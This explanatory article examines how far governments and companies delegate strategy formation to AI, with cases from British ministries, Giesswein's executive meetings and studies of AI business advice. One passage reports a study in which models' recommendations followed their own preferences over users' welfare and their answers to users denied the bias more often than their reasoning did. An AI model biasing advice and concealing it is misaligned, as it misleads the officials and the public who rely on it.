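# Delegating organizational and government strategy to AI systems

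## Strategy formation, delegation and oversight explained

Strategy formation is the work of setting an organization's goals and priorities and choosing a course toward them, before anyone carries out the plan. A ministry does this when it writes a ten-year transport plan, and a company does it when it decides which markets to enter or leave. Strategists read news, market reports and testimony and produce memos, plans and speeches. Computers struggled with such text until recently, as *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) points out, so they long had little part in strategy formation. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests with text. An official can now ask one to define a problem, list the options, rank them and write the plan.

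Handing any of these steps to an AI system is delegation, even if a person approves the result. Oversight is the ability of the people responsible to understand, question, change and reverse what the system contributed. The amount an institution delegates does not by itself determine whether it keeps oversight. Some writers fear that many small handovers could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions without any seizure of power.

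### The steps of strategy formation

An organization can form a strategy without planning one. Henry Mintzberg's *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" so that researchers could compare the strategy an organization intended with the one it followed. Mintzberg traced both at Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974 and in the United States government's conduct in Vietnam. By this definition, an AI system could shape a ministry's strategy through many routine memos, even if nobody asked it for a strategy.

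The deliberate part of the work is easier to divide. Herbert Simon divided decision-making into three phases: noticing that a decision is needed, working out the alternatives and criteria, and choosing. Dividing it into seven steps shows more clearly where an AI system can take part. For example, an imaginary transport ministry has to write a ten-year ports plan. The country has one large container port near the capital and four small regional ports, and the treasury will pay for one major expansion.

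| Step | The ministry's question | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Is the trouble congestion at the large port, decline at the small ones, or pollution? | Read complaints and old plans and propose a problem statement |
| Gathering evidence | What do traffic figures, studies and residents tell us? | Summarize the studies and sort the consultation replies |
| Choosing scenarios | Which futures should the plan be able to survive? | Describe a trade slump, a new class of larger ships, a rival port abroad |
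| Generating options | What could we build, close or change? | Produce a long list and cut it to a shortlist |
| Ranking options | Which option is best, and by what measure? | Score each option on cost, jobs and emissions, and propose weights |
| Drafting | How do we put the case? | Write the plan and the minister's summary |
| Adopting | Do we commit to it? | Usually nothing; with full delegation, its choice takes effect |

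Real ministries go back and forth between these steps. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, warn against picturing a strategic decision as an instant choice between known alternatives, because this leaves out how people found the problem and where they looked for answers. The early steps can determine much of the outcome. Defining the problem as "congestion at the large port", for example, favors expanding that port before anyone has scored an option. *Strategic Problem Formulation*, a review of five models of strategic decision-making, treats identifying and structuring problems as a critical task of senior management.

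Most of the right-hand column needs no new technology. Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It listed personalized teaching by AI, employers valuing practical skills over degrees, and students moving to short online courses. They then asked for a plan to thrive in the first scenario and got six points. When they described a school with a billion-dollar gift and a plan to specialize in technology, the model produced 15 arguments against the plan. A ports official could make the same requests with a few words changed. In British government, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a tool called Consult already groups the replies to public consultations. In a public demonstration, another tool, Redbox, processed a document on the electricity grid's problems and summarized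 ideas for solving them from a regulator's report.

### How a language model comes to recommend something

Suppose the official asks which port to expand, and the model recommends the large one. Several layers of influence shaped that answer, and only one of them came from the official.

The lowest layer is the training text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that during pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text, and the training process adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. In this way, the model picks up what people usually write about ports. If most published writing about them favors large hubs, the model is more likely to recommend the large port, whether or not a hub suits this country.

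The developer then trains the model further to make it useful. In a common method, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which raters preferred answers from a model tuned this way to those from an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. About 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the judgments for that tuning.

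Tuning can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three small open models on answers to American opinion surveys. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority view, such as that of Democrats as opposed to Republicans, from zero to 100% in steps of ten. On questions that the tuning data covered, the models favored the better-represented group more than the data did. For example, a model tuned on a 70/30 mix tended to side with the larger share more than 70% of the time. On other questions, the models leaned in the same direction, but less strongly. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the lean. A developer who never thought about ports could still give a model a lean on public spending that affects its ports plan, although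 writing such a plan is very different from answering a multiple-choice survey.

The deployer, the company or department that sets the model up for its staff, gives the next set of instructions. These are usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. The prompt can set the model's identity, values and style, and *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most platforms tell the model to conceal it. A contractor might write "prefer options that private investors could finance" into the system prompt for the ministry's assistant, and officials using the assistant would see only its recommendations. *Position is Power* (2025) found that models' rankings for allocating resources could move further from the baseline when the same demographic information appeared in the system prompt instead of the user's prompt.

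Developers decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, describes a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that can be changed on request. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then those of the user, in this case the ports official.

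The user's prompt still strongly affects the output. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite work in which the framing of the request explained about 90% of the variation in a model's answers to a political questionnaire. The documents supplied with the request matter too, so a ministry that attaches outdated traffic forecasts should expect an outdated plan. In a small test that Türkoğlu describes, a system that looked up answers in a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of the world leaders in office that year, but only 4% of those in office in 2018.

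A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Even when set to always choose the most likely word, commercial services do not reliably give the same answer, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The substance of advice can vary as well as the wording. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) put identical requests through a model five times and converted the written advice into recommended amounts. Most of the variation in those amounts came from differences in the written advice, and much less from the conversion. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measured similar shifts in meaning between runs when a model analyzed customer feedback, a task similar to sorting consultation replies. An official who asks only once cannot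 tell how typical the answer is.

The official can ask the model for its reasons and will get fluent ones. These may be good reasons, but the model generated them too, and Türkoğlu cautions that a readable explanation does not independently verify an answer.

### Tool, copilot and autopilot

How much this matters depends on how much work the ministry delegates. *Beyond Black Boxes*, the paper on an AI strategy assistant called Aristotle, distinguishes three degrees of delegation. A tool helps only when asked, as when an official requests a summary of a dredging study. A copilot shares the initiative. It might suggest closing a regional port when nobody had raised the idea, and the official might object, ask about the effect on jobs and request a revised proposal. An autopilot has the authority to make decisions, such as moving maintenance money between the five ports every quarter without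 anyone approving the transfers. Aristotle's designers chose the copilot mode because they believe new and high-stakes decisions call for human judgment.

These labels describe how a system is designed, but people can use a copilot in ways its designers did not plan. Suppose the ministry's rules require an official to review every draft. She reads the first one line by line, checks it against the port studies and reverses the ranking of two options. After the next dozen drafts turn out fine, and with a deadline close, she reads only the summary. Some months later she signs without reading. Her director takes her signature as proof that she checked the draft, and the minister takes the director's signature the same way. The software and the rules have not changed, but the system now decides what the plan contains.

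The things reviewers miss in a draft are often value judgments. The Institute for Government describes a policy maker who has a model write the first draft of advice to a minister and does not check whether the draft implicitly puts some political principles above others. The advice may then rest on assumptions that the minister rejects. For example, ranking five ports by cost per container involves a judgment about how much jobs in regional towns matter, even if the draft never mentions them.

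Some users hand over the whole task from the start. In the experiment behind *Beyond Black Boxes*, managers revised a start-up plan with the help of a chat assistant, and the researchers sorted 1,273 of their messages by purpose. 39% of users asked only one question. Within this group, 39% of requests were to do the entire task and 22% were to evaluate or refine a plan. Users who stayed longer collaborated more with the assistant, and requests to do the entire task fell from 32% of first messages to 19% of third messages. Part of that drop is probably due to selection, since many of the users who delegated the entire task left after one question. The participants were also paid volunteers working on an invented problem in a single session, so the experiment cannot show whether careful readers become less careful after months of acceptable drafts.

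### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who may know more and may want something different. The trouble comes from the combination, because an expert who shares the principal's aims will serve them well, and one whose every move the principal can watch and understand will find it hard to cheat. For example, an engineering firm that advises a ministry on which port to expand knows far more about dredging than the officials do, and may hope to win the construction contract. The ministry can bar the firm from bidding, pay for a second opinion, or sue.

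A language model partly fits this pattern. It has processed more text on ports than any official could read, and nobody can work out its reasons by inspecting its weights. Whether a model wants anything is disputed, but the problem arises either way if its recommendations lean in a direction the ministry would not have chosen and the ministry cannot easily tell. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers evidence of both. In a task on choosing activities, the models' own measured preferences typically explained their bias better than the users' welfare did. Denials of the bias were also more common in the answers shown to users than in the models' written reasoning.

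The usual remedies for principal-agent problems work poorly on AI models. A model has no fee or career to lose, and a lawsuit would have to name the developer or the contractor. A model also serves several principals at once, as OpenAI's order of priority shows. The people involved are agents too, since the official works for the minister and the minister works for the voters. An overworked official has her own reasons to forward a draft she has not read.

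### Why strategy is harder to oversee than routine decisions

Suppose the large port also uses AI to predict when its cranes will break down. Everyone agrees that a working crane is better than a broken one. Each prediction proves right or wrong within weeks, and after a year there are enough of them to calculate an error rate. If the rate is too high, the manager switches the system off. With the ports plan, people don't all agree on what counts as a good result, and results don't come quickly or often enough for anyone to calculate an error rate and use it to decide whether to switch the system off.

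People dispute the goal of a strategy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that a pluralistic society has no "undisputable public good" and that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". Exporters want short queues at the large port, the regional towns want jobs, and residents near the docks want cleaner air. Nutt and Wilson list competing interests, and the political pressure that comes with them, among the features of a strategic decision. A reviewer who disagrees with the model's ranking therefore often cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or weighed the same facts differently.

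The results also come late. Csaszar and colleagues list "delayed and noisy feedback" among the reasons why strategic decisions are hard for anyone. A new terminal may open eight years after the recommendation, and by then trade routes, fuel prices and the government may all have changed. The developer will have replaced the model long before then, so even a clear result would apply to a system that nobody uses any more. Nutt and Wilson note that strategic decisions are difficult to reverse once money and people are tied up in them, and a decision to build a breakwater is harder to reverse than most. Oversight is therefore useful only if it happens before construction starts.

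Each strategic decision is nearly unique. A ministry that writes a ports plan every ten years produces four in forty years, which is too few, under conditions too varied, to estimate an error rate. A single outcome is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck and nobody can observe how a port the ministry did not build would have performed.

All of this was true of human strategists too. Ministries never had a good way to grade their advice, so they judged the adviser by reputation, interests and response to questioning. Unlike a consultant, a model can be questioned at any length and rerun with different assumptions at almost no cost. But officials need to know ports well enough to notice a bad answer. The Institute for Government points out that officials have tended to build this knowledge by gathering and summarizing evidence themselves, which is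 among the first work they now hand over to AI.

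## How far governments and companies use AI to form strategy

Governments do not publish figures on how often they use AI systems to help form strategy, so the evidence comes from ministers' remarks, freedom-of-information requests, surveys and interviews of officials, and a newspaper's attempt to find AI-written text in published documents. The most detailed account from inside a company covers a year of executive meetings at an Austrian shoe manufacturer.

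### What ministers ask chatbots

The prompts that ministers write would be the most direct evidence of how they use AI, but few have become public. New Scientist used Britain's freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a review by the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a list of seven fairly simple questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were adopting AI so slowly.

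The last question is relevant to strategy because Kyle's department was responsible for AI policy, and a shortage of skills would call for different measures than high costs would. By asking it, Kyle delegated to ChatGPT a small part of defining the problem, which is the first step in forming a strategy. The list does not show whether the answer influenced him or whether his officials had already given him a better one.

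Other people then asked for broader sets of prompts from the British government, which rejected the requests as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch looked for similar requests that had succeeded in Germany and Switzerland and found none, so it sent its own to the German government. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had so far not used AI chatbots in his official role. But Wildberger told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, in particular Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, then thinks about the result and tries again, usually for four or five rounds.

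Both statements could be literally true if the ministry defines official use narrowly. AlgorithmWatch doubts that a digital minister's thinking could fall outside his job, which seems right given how much of his day is involved. A ministry's denial is therefore weak evidence that its minister works without AI. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its review.

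Wildberger describes using AI roughly as a copilot that supplies structure and extra ideas while he decides what to keep. Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, also found evidence of ministers using chatbots to structure ideas and organize information. These accounts show that some ministers use AI while still forming their views, but not which of the resulting ideas came from the model. After five rounds with a chatbot, a minister may no longer know either.

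In a speech, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, described trying an AI tool on a law for the "active pension", a plan to encourage people to work past retirement age. He called what it offered astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but gave no details of the tool. He referred to the law as a project the government had already decided on, which suggests that the AI helped with the text and not with the choice of policy. It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether any of the AI's wording reached the law.

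### Official tools and unofficial use

In summer 2025, the British government's document assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, who sent it about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each. The government was then promoting Redbox as a leading example of AI in government, but by October it was winding the tool down.

Officials kept using chatbots after Redbox closed. Microsoft had made its Copilot Chat free to many departments, which removed much of the reason to maintain a separate tool. The Cabinet Office is replacing Redbox with Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged access to a business version of ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. Redbox had also relied on commercial models, so its closure mainly changed who supplied the interface. The message count includes every kind of request, so asking for a summary of a regulator's report and asking for a ranking of policy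 options would each have added one message.

Surveys can roughly separate these uses. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers by the FDA, a trade union. Nearly two in three had used AI. Of those, nine in ten said they used it only for basic administrative tasks, such as managing meetings and help with communications. So 6% or 7% of all the managers surveyed had used AI for anything more demanding. Any who used it for strategy would be in that group, unless some managers counted drafting policy advice as help with communications.

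Use has probably grown since then. But in the latest Civil Service People Survey, only about 26% of civil servants said AI was saving them more than an hour a week, though 71% expected it to change their job significantly within five years. The government is also encouraging more use. In October 2026, the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged officials to limit their use of AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*).

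Figures for official tools don't include all AI use. A senior official who has run AI programs in several departments, and whose name was changed, told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. Researchers call it "shadow use" when staff adopt AI tools for their work without formal approval or established rules.

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research center, examined eight administrations, including the city of Copenhagen, Germany's development ministry and the Commission's own digital department. The researchers held 31 interviews between March and November 2025 about both official and unofficial AI use, but did not count unofficial users. Interviewees most often used AI to write, summarize and find their way through documents, and they reported the greatest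 benefits in preparing briefs, notes and emails. Some also used it to generate alternatives, test ideas and structure their thinking.

Several interviewees said that staff used outside tools through their personal accounts because official tools often had fewer functions or, in some administrations, did not exist. One data scientist suspected that this "grey area use" was "very significant". Another admitted that they had become more dependent on AI than they would like.

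Thirty-one interviews cannot show how common these uses are, and the researchers chose people with experience of AI projects, who probably use AI more than their colleagues do. Mikalef and colleagues cite a survey from early 2024 in which 30% of public managers said they used ChatGPT or similar tools at work and another 44% said they planned to. That survey is now old, and it covered all kinds of work without a separate figure for strategy.

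### AI-written text in policy documents

Anyone can examine published documents for signs of AI writing, even when officials keep their use of AI secret. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, used the AI-detection program Pangram to check 260 policy documents that the British government had released over four months. The Russian news site Infox.ru (2026) reported the results in December. The newspaper found that AI had written or helped to write about 18 of the documents (7%). It attributed 85% of the content of one recent Ministry of Defence document to AI or to writing with its help, and more than 70% in several documents from the foreign and environment ministries.

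Detectors like Pangram use patterns in vocabulary and sentence structure to estimate the probability that AI wrote a text. They can flag human writing and miss AI writing, especially if someone has edited the text or mixed the two. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of the documents that people wrote unaided, a mostly human-written set of 260 would produce about five false alarms, more than a quarter of the 18 flagged. With an error rate of 0.1%, there would probably be none. Heavy editing lowers the count by hiding AI text from the detector. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 7%.

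Running the same detector on government documents from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would show how often it misclassifies officials' formulaic prose as AI-written, because almost every flag in that set would be an error.

Even a perfect detector would measure only how much of a plan's text AI wrote, so the Telegraph's figures are very weak evidence of who chose the policy. Suppose officials at the imaginary transport ministry spend months studying the five ports, decide to expand the large one, and have a model write up their decision. The detector might attribute 85% of the plan to AI. In another ministry, an official asks a model which port to expand, accepts its answer and writes the whole plan herself. The detector would find no AI text, although she delegated far more of the strategy.

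The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. It disclosed this in response to a freedom-of-information request, as Thomas (2026) reported in November in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Five months earlier, the defense secretary and senior leaders had written to all staff about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries. The ministry published their letter as *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026).

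Ministers have told parliament in general terms how officials use AI. In an answer from the Ministry of Defence (2025), the minister Luke Pollard said officials could use approved AI tools for background research and editing, but drafted and approved all ministerial correspondence themselves. His colleague Maria Eagle, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, said the ministry was testing AI tools to speed up policy work as well as routine administration. Without central records, outsiders cannot easily find out how far policy teams' use of AI goes beyond research and editing.

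The ministry did disclose AI use in one major strategy, the Strategic Defence Review, where AI helped the review team analyze responses to 23 propositions. According to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*, more than 1,700 people and organizations sent in over 8,000 responses, totaling more than 2.2 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 147 hours to read them. Pollard said in October 2024 that the three reviewers, George Robertson, Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill, made all the drafting decisions. The ministry would not say which AI program it used.

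In this case AI helped gather evidence for a national strategy, and ministers said so while the work was under way. Pollard's assurance covers the drafting but not how the program sorted or condensed the responses before the reviewers considered them. The text was so long that the reviewers would have needed someone or something to condense it.

Other public bodies have withheld information for more ordinary reasons. The Scottish Government refused to detail its AI contracts and spending because the information was spread across departments and collecting it would have cost more than the £600 limit for a request. The National Archives in London would not name the AI tools it uses, saying this could harm its cybersecurity. Neither refusal suggests that the body had delegated its strategy to AI, since a request can fail even when there is nothing embarrassing to find.

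New Zealand's defense force instead tells its personnel to declare when they have used Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, to create documents and briefings. If staff follow this rule, readers can learn that AI was involved without using a detector, but a declaration alone would not show whether the AI corrected a sentence or made a recommendation.

### Official positions for AI systems

A few governments have given AI systems titles. Albania has an "AI minister" called Diella, meant to handle public procurement, the government's purchases from private suppliers. These decisions can involve a lot of money and a risk of corruption, but they usually come after the government has decided what it needs, so Diella's job is more about carrying out strategy than forming it.

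Two other roles are closer to strategy formation. The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to make an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given one a place on its board. Cabinets and boards set priorities, but a title shows only that the system has a place in the process. Members could ignore its advice, and a chatbot with no title could strongly influence a minister who consults it every morning. Minutes showing that members changed a plan because of the system's advice would be much better evidence of influence than the announcement of its appointment.

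### A year of executive meetings at Giesswein

Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover private companies, so outsiders seldom learn how executives use AI. Surveys of companies mostly cover work in general rather than strategy. Mikalef and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 90% of the surveyed companies reported regular use of personal AI tools for work tasks. This suggests that shadow use is common in business too, but the figure does not separate routine uses, such as an employee tidying up an email, from strategic ones, such as a chief executive asking which market to enter.

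*When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) examines a single firm much more closely. Christian Stadler is a professor of strategic management, and Martin Reeves chairs Boston Consulting Group's research institute. Starting in October 2023, they joined executive meetings at Giesswein, a family company with $85 million in revenue that sells wool sneakers. Over the following year, the company decided to outsource all its production, turn its Austrian factories into a logistics hub, sell a sewing factory in Slovakia and enter the American market.

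The researchers brought ChatGPT into this work in three ways:

- They gave it the agenda and asked what the executives should discuss, then showed them its suggestions as each item came up. For the outsourcing decision, they also asked for arguments on both sides.
- They wrote prompts during the meetings, based on what the executives were saying. When the talk turned to an underused production line, ChatGPT listed other products the company could make from the same material. One was wool blankets, which the executives had already considered.
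- After meetings, they asked it questions the executives had left open, such as how to enter the American market. Sometimes they passed on the question unchanged, and sometimes they guided a longer conversation.

The executives found the tool's answers commonplace or clichéd when the researchers only entered the agenda or a question. They found the tool highly useful when an adviser with strategy experience, but no special knowledge of the company, guided it. To the researchers' surprise, its greatest benefit came from being slow and awkward. The executives had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences, and the interruptions made them stop and think. This helped most when they discussed closing the factory at the company's headquarters, an emotional subject after more than 50 years there.

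ChatGPT also saved time. When the executives wondered what it would cost to refurbish the Slovakian factory if they kept it, ChatGPT quickly produced an estimate accurate enough for them to move on. It also wrote a press release that the company would previously have paid an agency to write.

However, the executives came to rely on ChatGPT's long lists. Before one announcement, it listed many issues the company had to deal with but left out the possible legal implications. The executives might normally have thought of these themselves, but they missed them and had to find a solution afterward. The researchers call this an "illusion" of completeness. Fact-checking the list would not have caught the omission.

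The trial is good evidence that a company used AI while making decisions about its future, but weaker evidence that AI improved those decisions. The researchers judged the results largely by interviewing the two brothers who run the company, and they reported no comparison with similar meetings that had the same adviser but no ChatGPT. Some of the benefit may have come from having an outsider in the room. The finding that AI works best alongside a strategy adviser also serves a consulting firm's interests. The trial used a model from 2023, so the complaint about clichés may not apply to current models.

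The executives set the goals and the agenda, and the researchers do not credit ChatGPT with the decision to outsource, the sale in Slovakia or the move into America.

### Whether AI has settled a government's priorities

There is strong evidence that governments and companies use AI to draft, summarize and structure ideas, because it comes from ministers, officials and executives describing their own work. None of these accounts shows an AI system deciding what a government or company should aim for. The best-known claim that an AI system did something like this concerns the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025.

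Observers worked backward from the published tariff rates to a simple formula. It divided the US goods trade deficit with a country by the value of US goods imports from that country, then halved the result. For example, if the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $60 billion, the deficit would be $40 billion and the tariff would be 20%. The formula produced high rates for some very poor countries that could afford few American products. People then found that several chatbots offered much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic and risky.

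AlgorithmWatch opens with this example but concedes that the link can't be proven. The match is weak evidence because it would also be likely if no official had asked a chatbot. Anyone who needed to quickly calculate tariffs for many countries, and wanted them to rise with the trade deficit, might divide the deficit by imports. The officials and the models could have reached the same idea separately or taken it from the same sources. A prompt from before the announcement, a draft containing the model's answer, or testimony from someone who did the calculation would be much stronger evidence.

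The administration already wanted to use tariffs to reduce trade deficits, so even proof that a chatbot supplied the formula would not show that it chose the goal. The chatbot would have supplied the method for turning that goal into tariff rates, which is still a large part of the policy for a country that faces a high rate.

Such cases may exist even though none has been proven. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to talk about their use of AI, and a minister has little reason to disclose that a chatbot chose the government's priorities. Finding such a case would require the prompts, the answers and the successive drafts of a decision. The British government has refused wider requests for prompts, and its defense ministry does not centrally track which policy documents involved AI.

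## How good AI strategic advice is

The case for delegating strategy to AI starts with the weaknesses of human strategists. Managers consider only a few factors at a time, answer the same question differently on different days, and often receive information filtered by office politics. Seasoned experts often forecast no better than chance, according to research cited in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). A language model draws on far more cases than any person could study, and it can compare hundreds of options without getting tired.

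AI advice is also cheap. Organizations rarely commissioned thorough critiques of their plans because each one took skilled staff days, and people hesitate to tell a chief executive that a plan is bad. Csaszar and colleagues argue that AI removes both obstacles. On this view, AI advice can be useful without being brilliant. A small port authority that cannot afford consultants, for example, gains from an adviser as good as an average consultant. If AI advice is better than what a ministry gets now, refusing it leaves the public with worse decisions, such as badly chosen ports.

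### Writing and judging business plans

Csaszar and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and mentoring. The model received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, including the solution and how to reach customers. Then 250 people with investing experience rated either the human or the AI version of each plan, without knowing which it was.

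The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a small gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI version would beat a randomly chosen human one about 54% of the time. The researchers had corrected the spelling in the human plans, so spelling does not explain the gap. The whole gain came from plans that the accelerator had rejected, whose AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. The AI versions of accepted plans did no better than the originals. GPT-3.5 also relied on a person to define the problem.

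The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition, using the judges' criteria. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The two sets of scores agreed most on finances and least on how innovative an idea was. The model's average scores matched the judges' average better than individual judges matched each other, but averaging removes much of the noise from a set of scores, so this comparison favors the model.

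Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, found that single AI evaluations of business models were often inconsistent and biased, but that averaging them produced rankings close to those of human experts. They used several language models, with varied prompts and roles, to rank 60 AI-generated business models in one study and 60 from a competition in another.

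Pooling answers from repeated runs works because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a model recommends the large port in six out of ten runs and a regional port in the other four. An official who asks once has a 40% chance of getting the minority answer, while one who asks 50 times will usually see which answer is more common. But if the model overrates large ports because its training text overstates their merits, all 50 runs will share that error.

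These studies measured whether AI pleased or agreed with human judges. An experiment by researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD did the same. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that a simulated board of AI systems and groups of people discussed the same business case, and evaluators rated the AI board higher on decision quality, use of evidence and planning. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. Nobody carried out the boards' decisions, so we can't tell from the ratings which would have worked.

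### Running a simulated company

In a business simulation, each decision has a result, although the game's designers determine it. From February to July 2024, Cambridge researchers had 344 people and the model GPT-4o each run an imaginary car company. The human players were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Players had to maximize the company's market value while keeping a virtual board from firing them for as long as possible.

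GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure, including market share and profit. But the virtual board fired the model sooner than it fired the students, according to the researchers' account quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* The model did badly after sudden shocks such as the market collapse during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said it was "not very good at handling abrupt changes", Entrepreneur reported.

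An adviser like this could look excellent for years and then fail when an institution most needs good advice. A ministry that compared only average results would miss this risk. The experiment tested only one AI model, though, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) notes that Mudassir's own company designed the game. The company had an interest in a striking result, although a result in which the board fires the AI early does not obviously promote the company.

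GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models, including much newer ones, on a simulation business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Investing in the new technology too early leaves the company short of cash, and ignoring it leads to decline. Allen and McDonald changed the names and rewrote the background text so that the models could not recall published solutions.

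Players' scores in the game gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery. The best models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 business students. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. These later models made high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one, and they tended to get fired earlier. They also invested too little in the new battery in a version of the game where nobody could be fired.

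The students had an advantage because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The ranking also depends on the scoring. Players are not told whether to maximize profit, revenue or growth, so an owner who cared only about eight years of profit might have preferred GPT-5's choices. Advice on the ports plan is hard to grade for the same reason. The result shows that a newer model is not automatically a better strategist, but developers have since replaced these models, and their successors may or may not have the same weakness.

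### Managers working with an AI assistant

Most institutions that use AI for strategy keep a person involved, so the quality of the combined work matters more than the quality of the AI's answer alone. *Beyond Black Boxes* tested this combination in a December 2024 trial with 976 managers. Each manager first worked alone on a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. The managers were then randomly assigned to revise their plans without AI, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a simplified version of Aristotle. This version also ran on GPT-4o, but it sent each request either to an assistant that proposed a theory of how the business would create value or to one that coached the manager on improving such a theory.

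Two experts scored the plans from one to five without knowing who had used AI. The managers also estimated their plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in it from one to seven. The table gives the average change compared with managers who had no AI.

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' quality score (1–5) | +0.26 | No clear change |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | No clear change |
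| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points (borderline) | +3.3 points |
| Managers' confidence (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

Ordinary GPT-4o made the managers' plans slightly better and the managers slightly more confident. Aristotle raised their confidence by about as much but did not improve the average plan, so a manager's increased confidence is weak evidence that the AI has helped.

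Aristotle's effects differed between groups. Among the 184 people with at least ten years of managerial experience, it raised the quality score by 0.42. The researchers say these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but in their results the managers' confidence also rose, by 0.39 points, more than in the full sample. Among the 113 participants with doctorates, Aristotle raised their own estimate of success by 8.4 points, with no clear gain in quality.

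The researchers suggest that experienced managers used Aristotle to check their own judgment, while people with doctorates handed it the task. Of the doctorate holders who used Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used ordinary GPT-4o. They may have trusted Aristotle because it used the familiar language of theories and causes, or they may have wanted to save effort. The messages only partly support the researchers' explanation, because requests to evaluate or refine a plan made up 36% of messages to Aristotle among both managers and doctorate holders. These groups were small and the trial compared many outcomes, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

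The task was simple, and the full version of Aristotle has ten assistants, so the trial is weak evidence of what a better tool could do. But an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, described in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a 2026 journal issue on the subject, also found that AI help did not improve judgment. People who used a language model to think through strategic problems considered more factors, but in less depth, and their predictions did not get better.

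### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting tests compare predictions with real outcomes, so they don't depend on judges' opinions or the rules of a game. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. Nineteen AI models read 500-word summaries and predicted, for every pair of projects, which would raise more. All the projects had launched after the models' training ended. A group of 346 managers judged the same pairs, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30.

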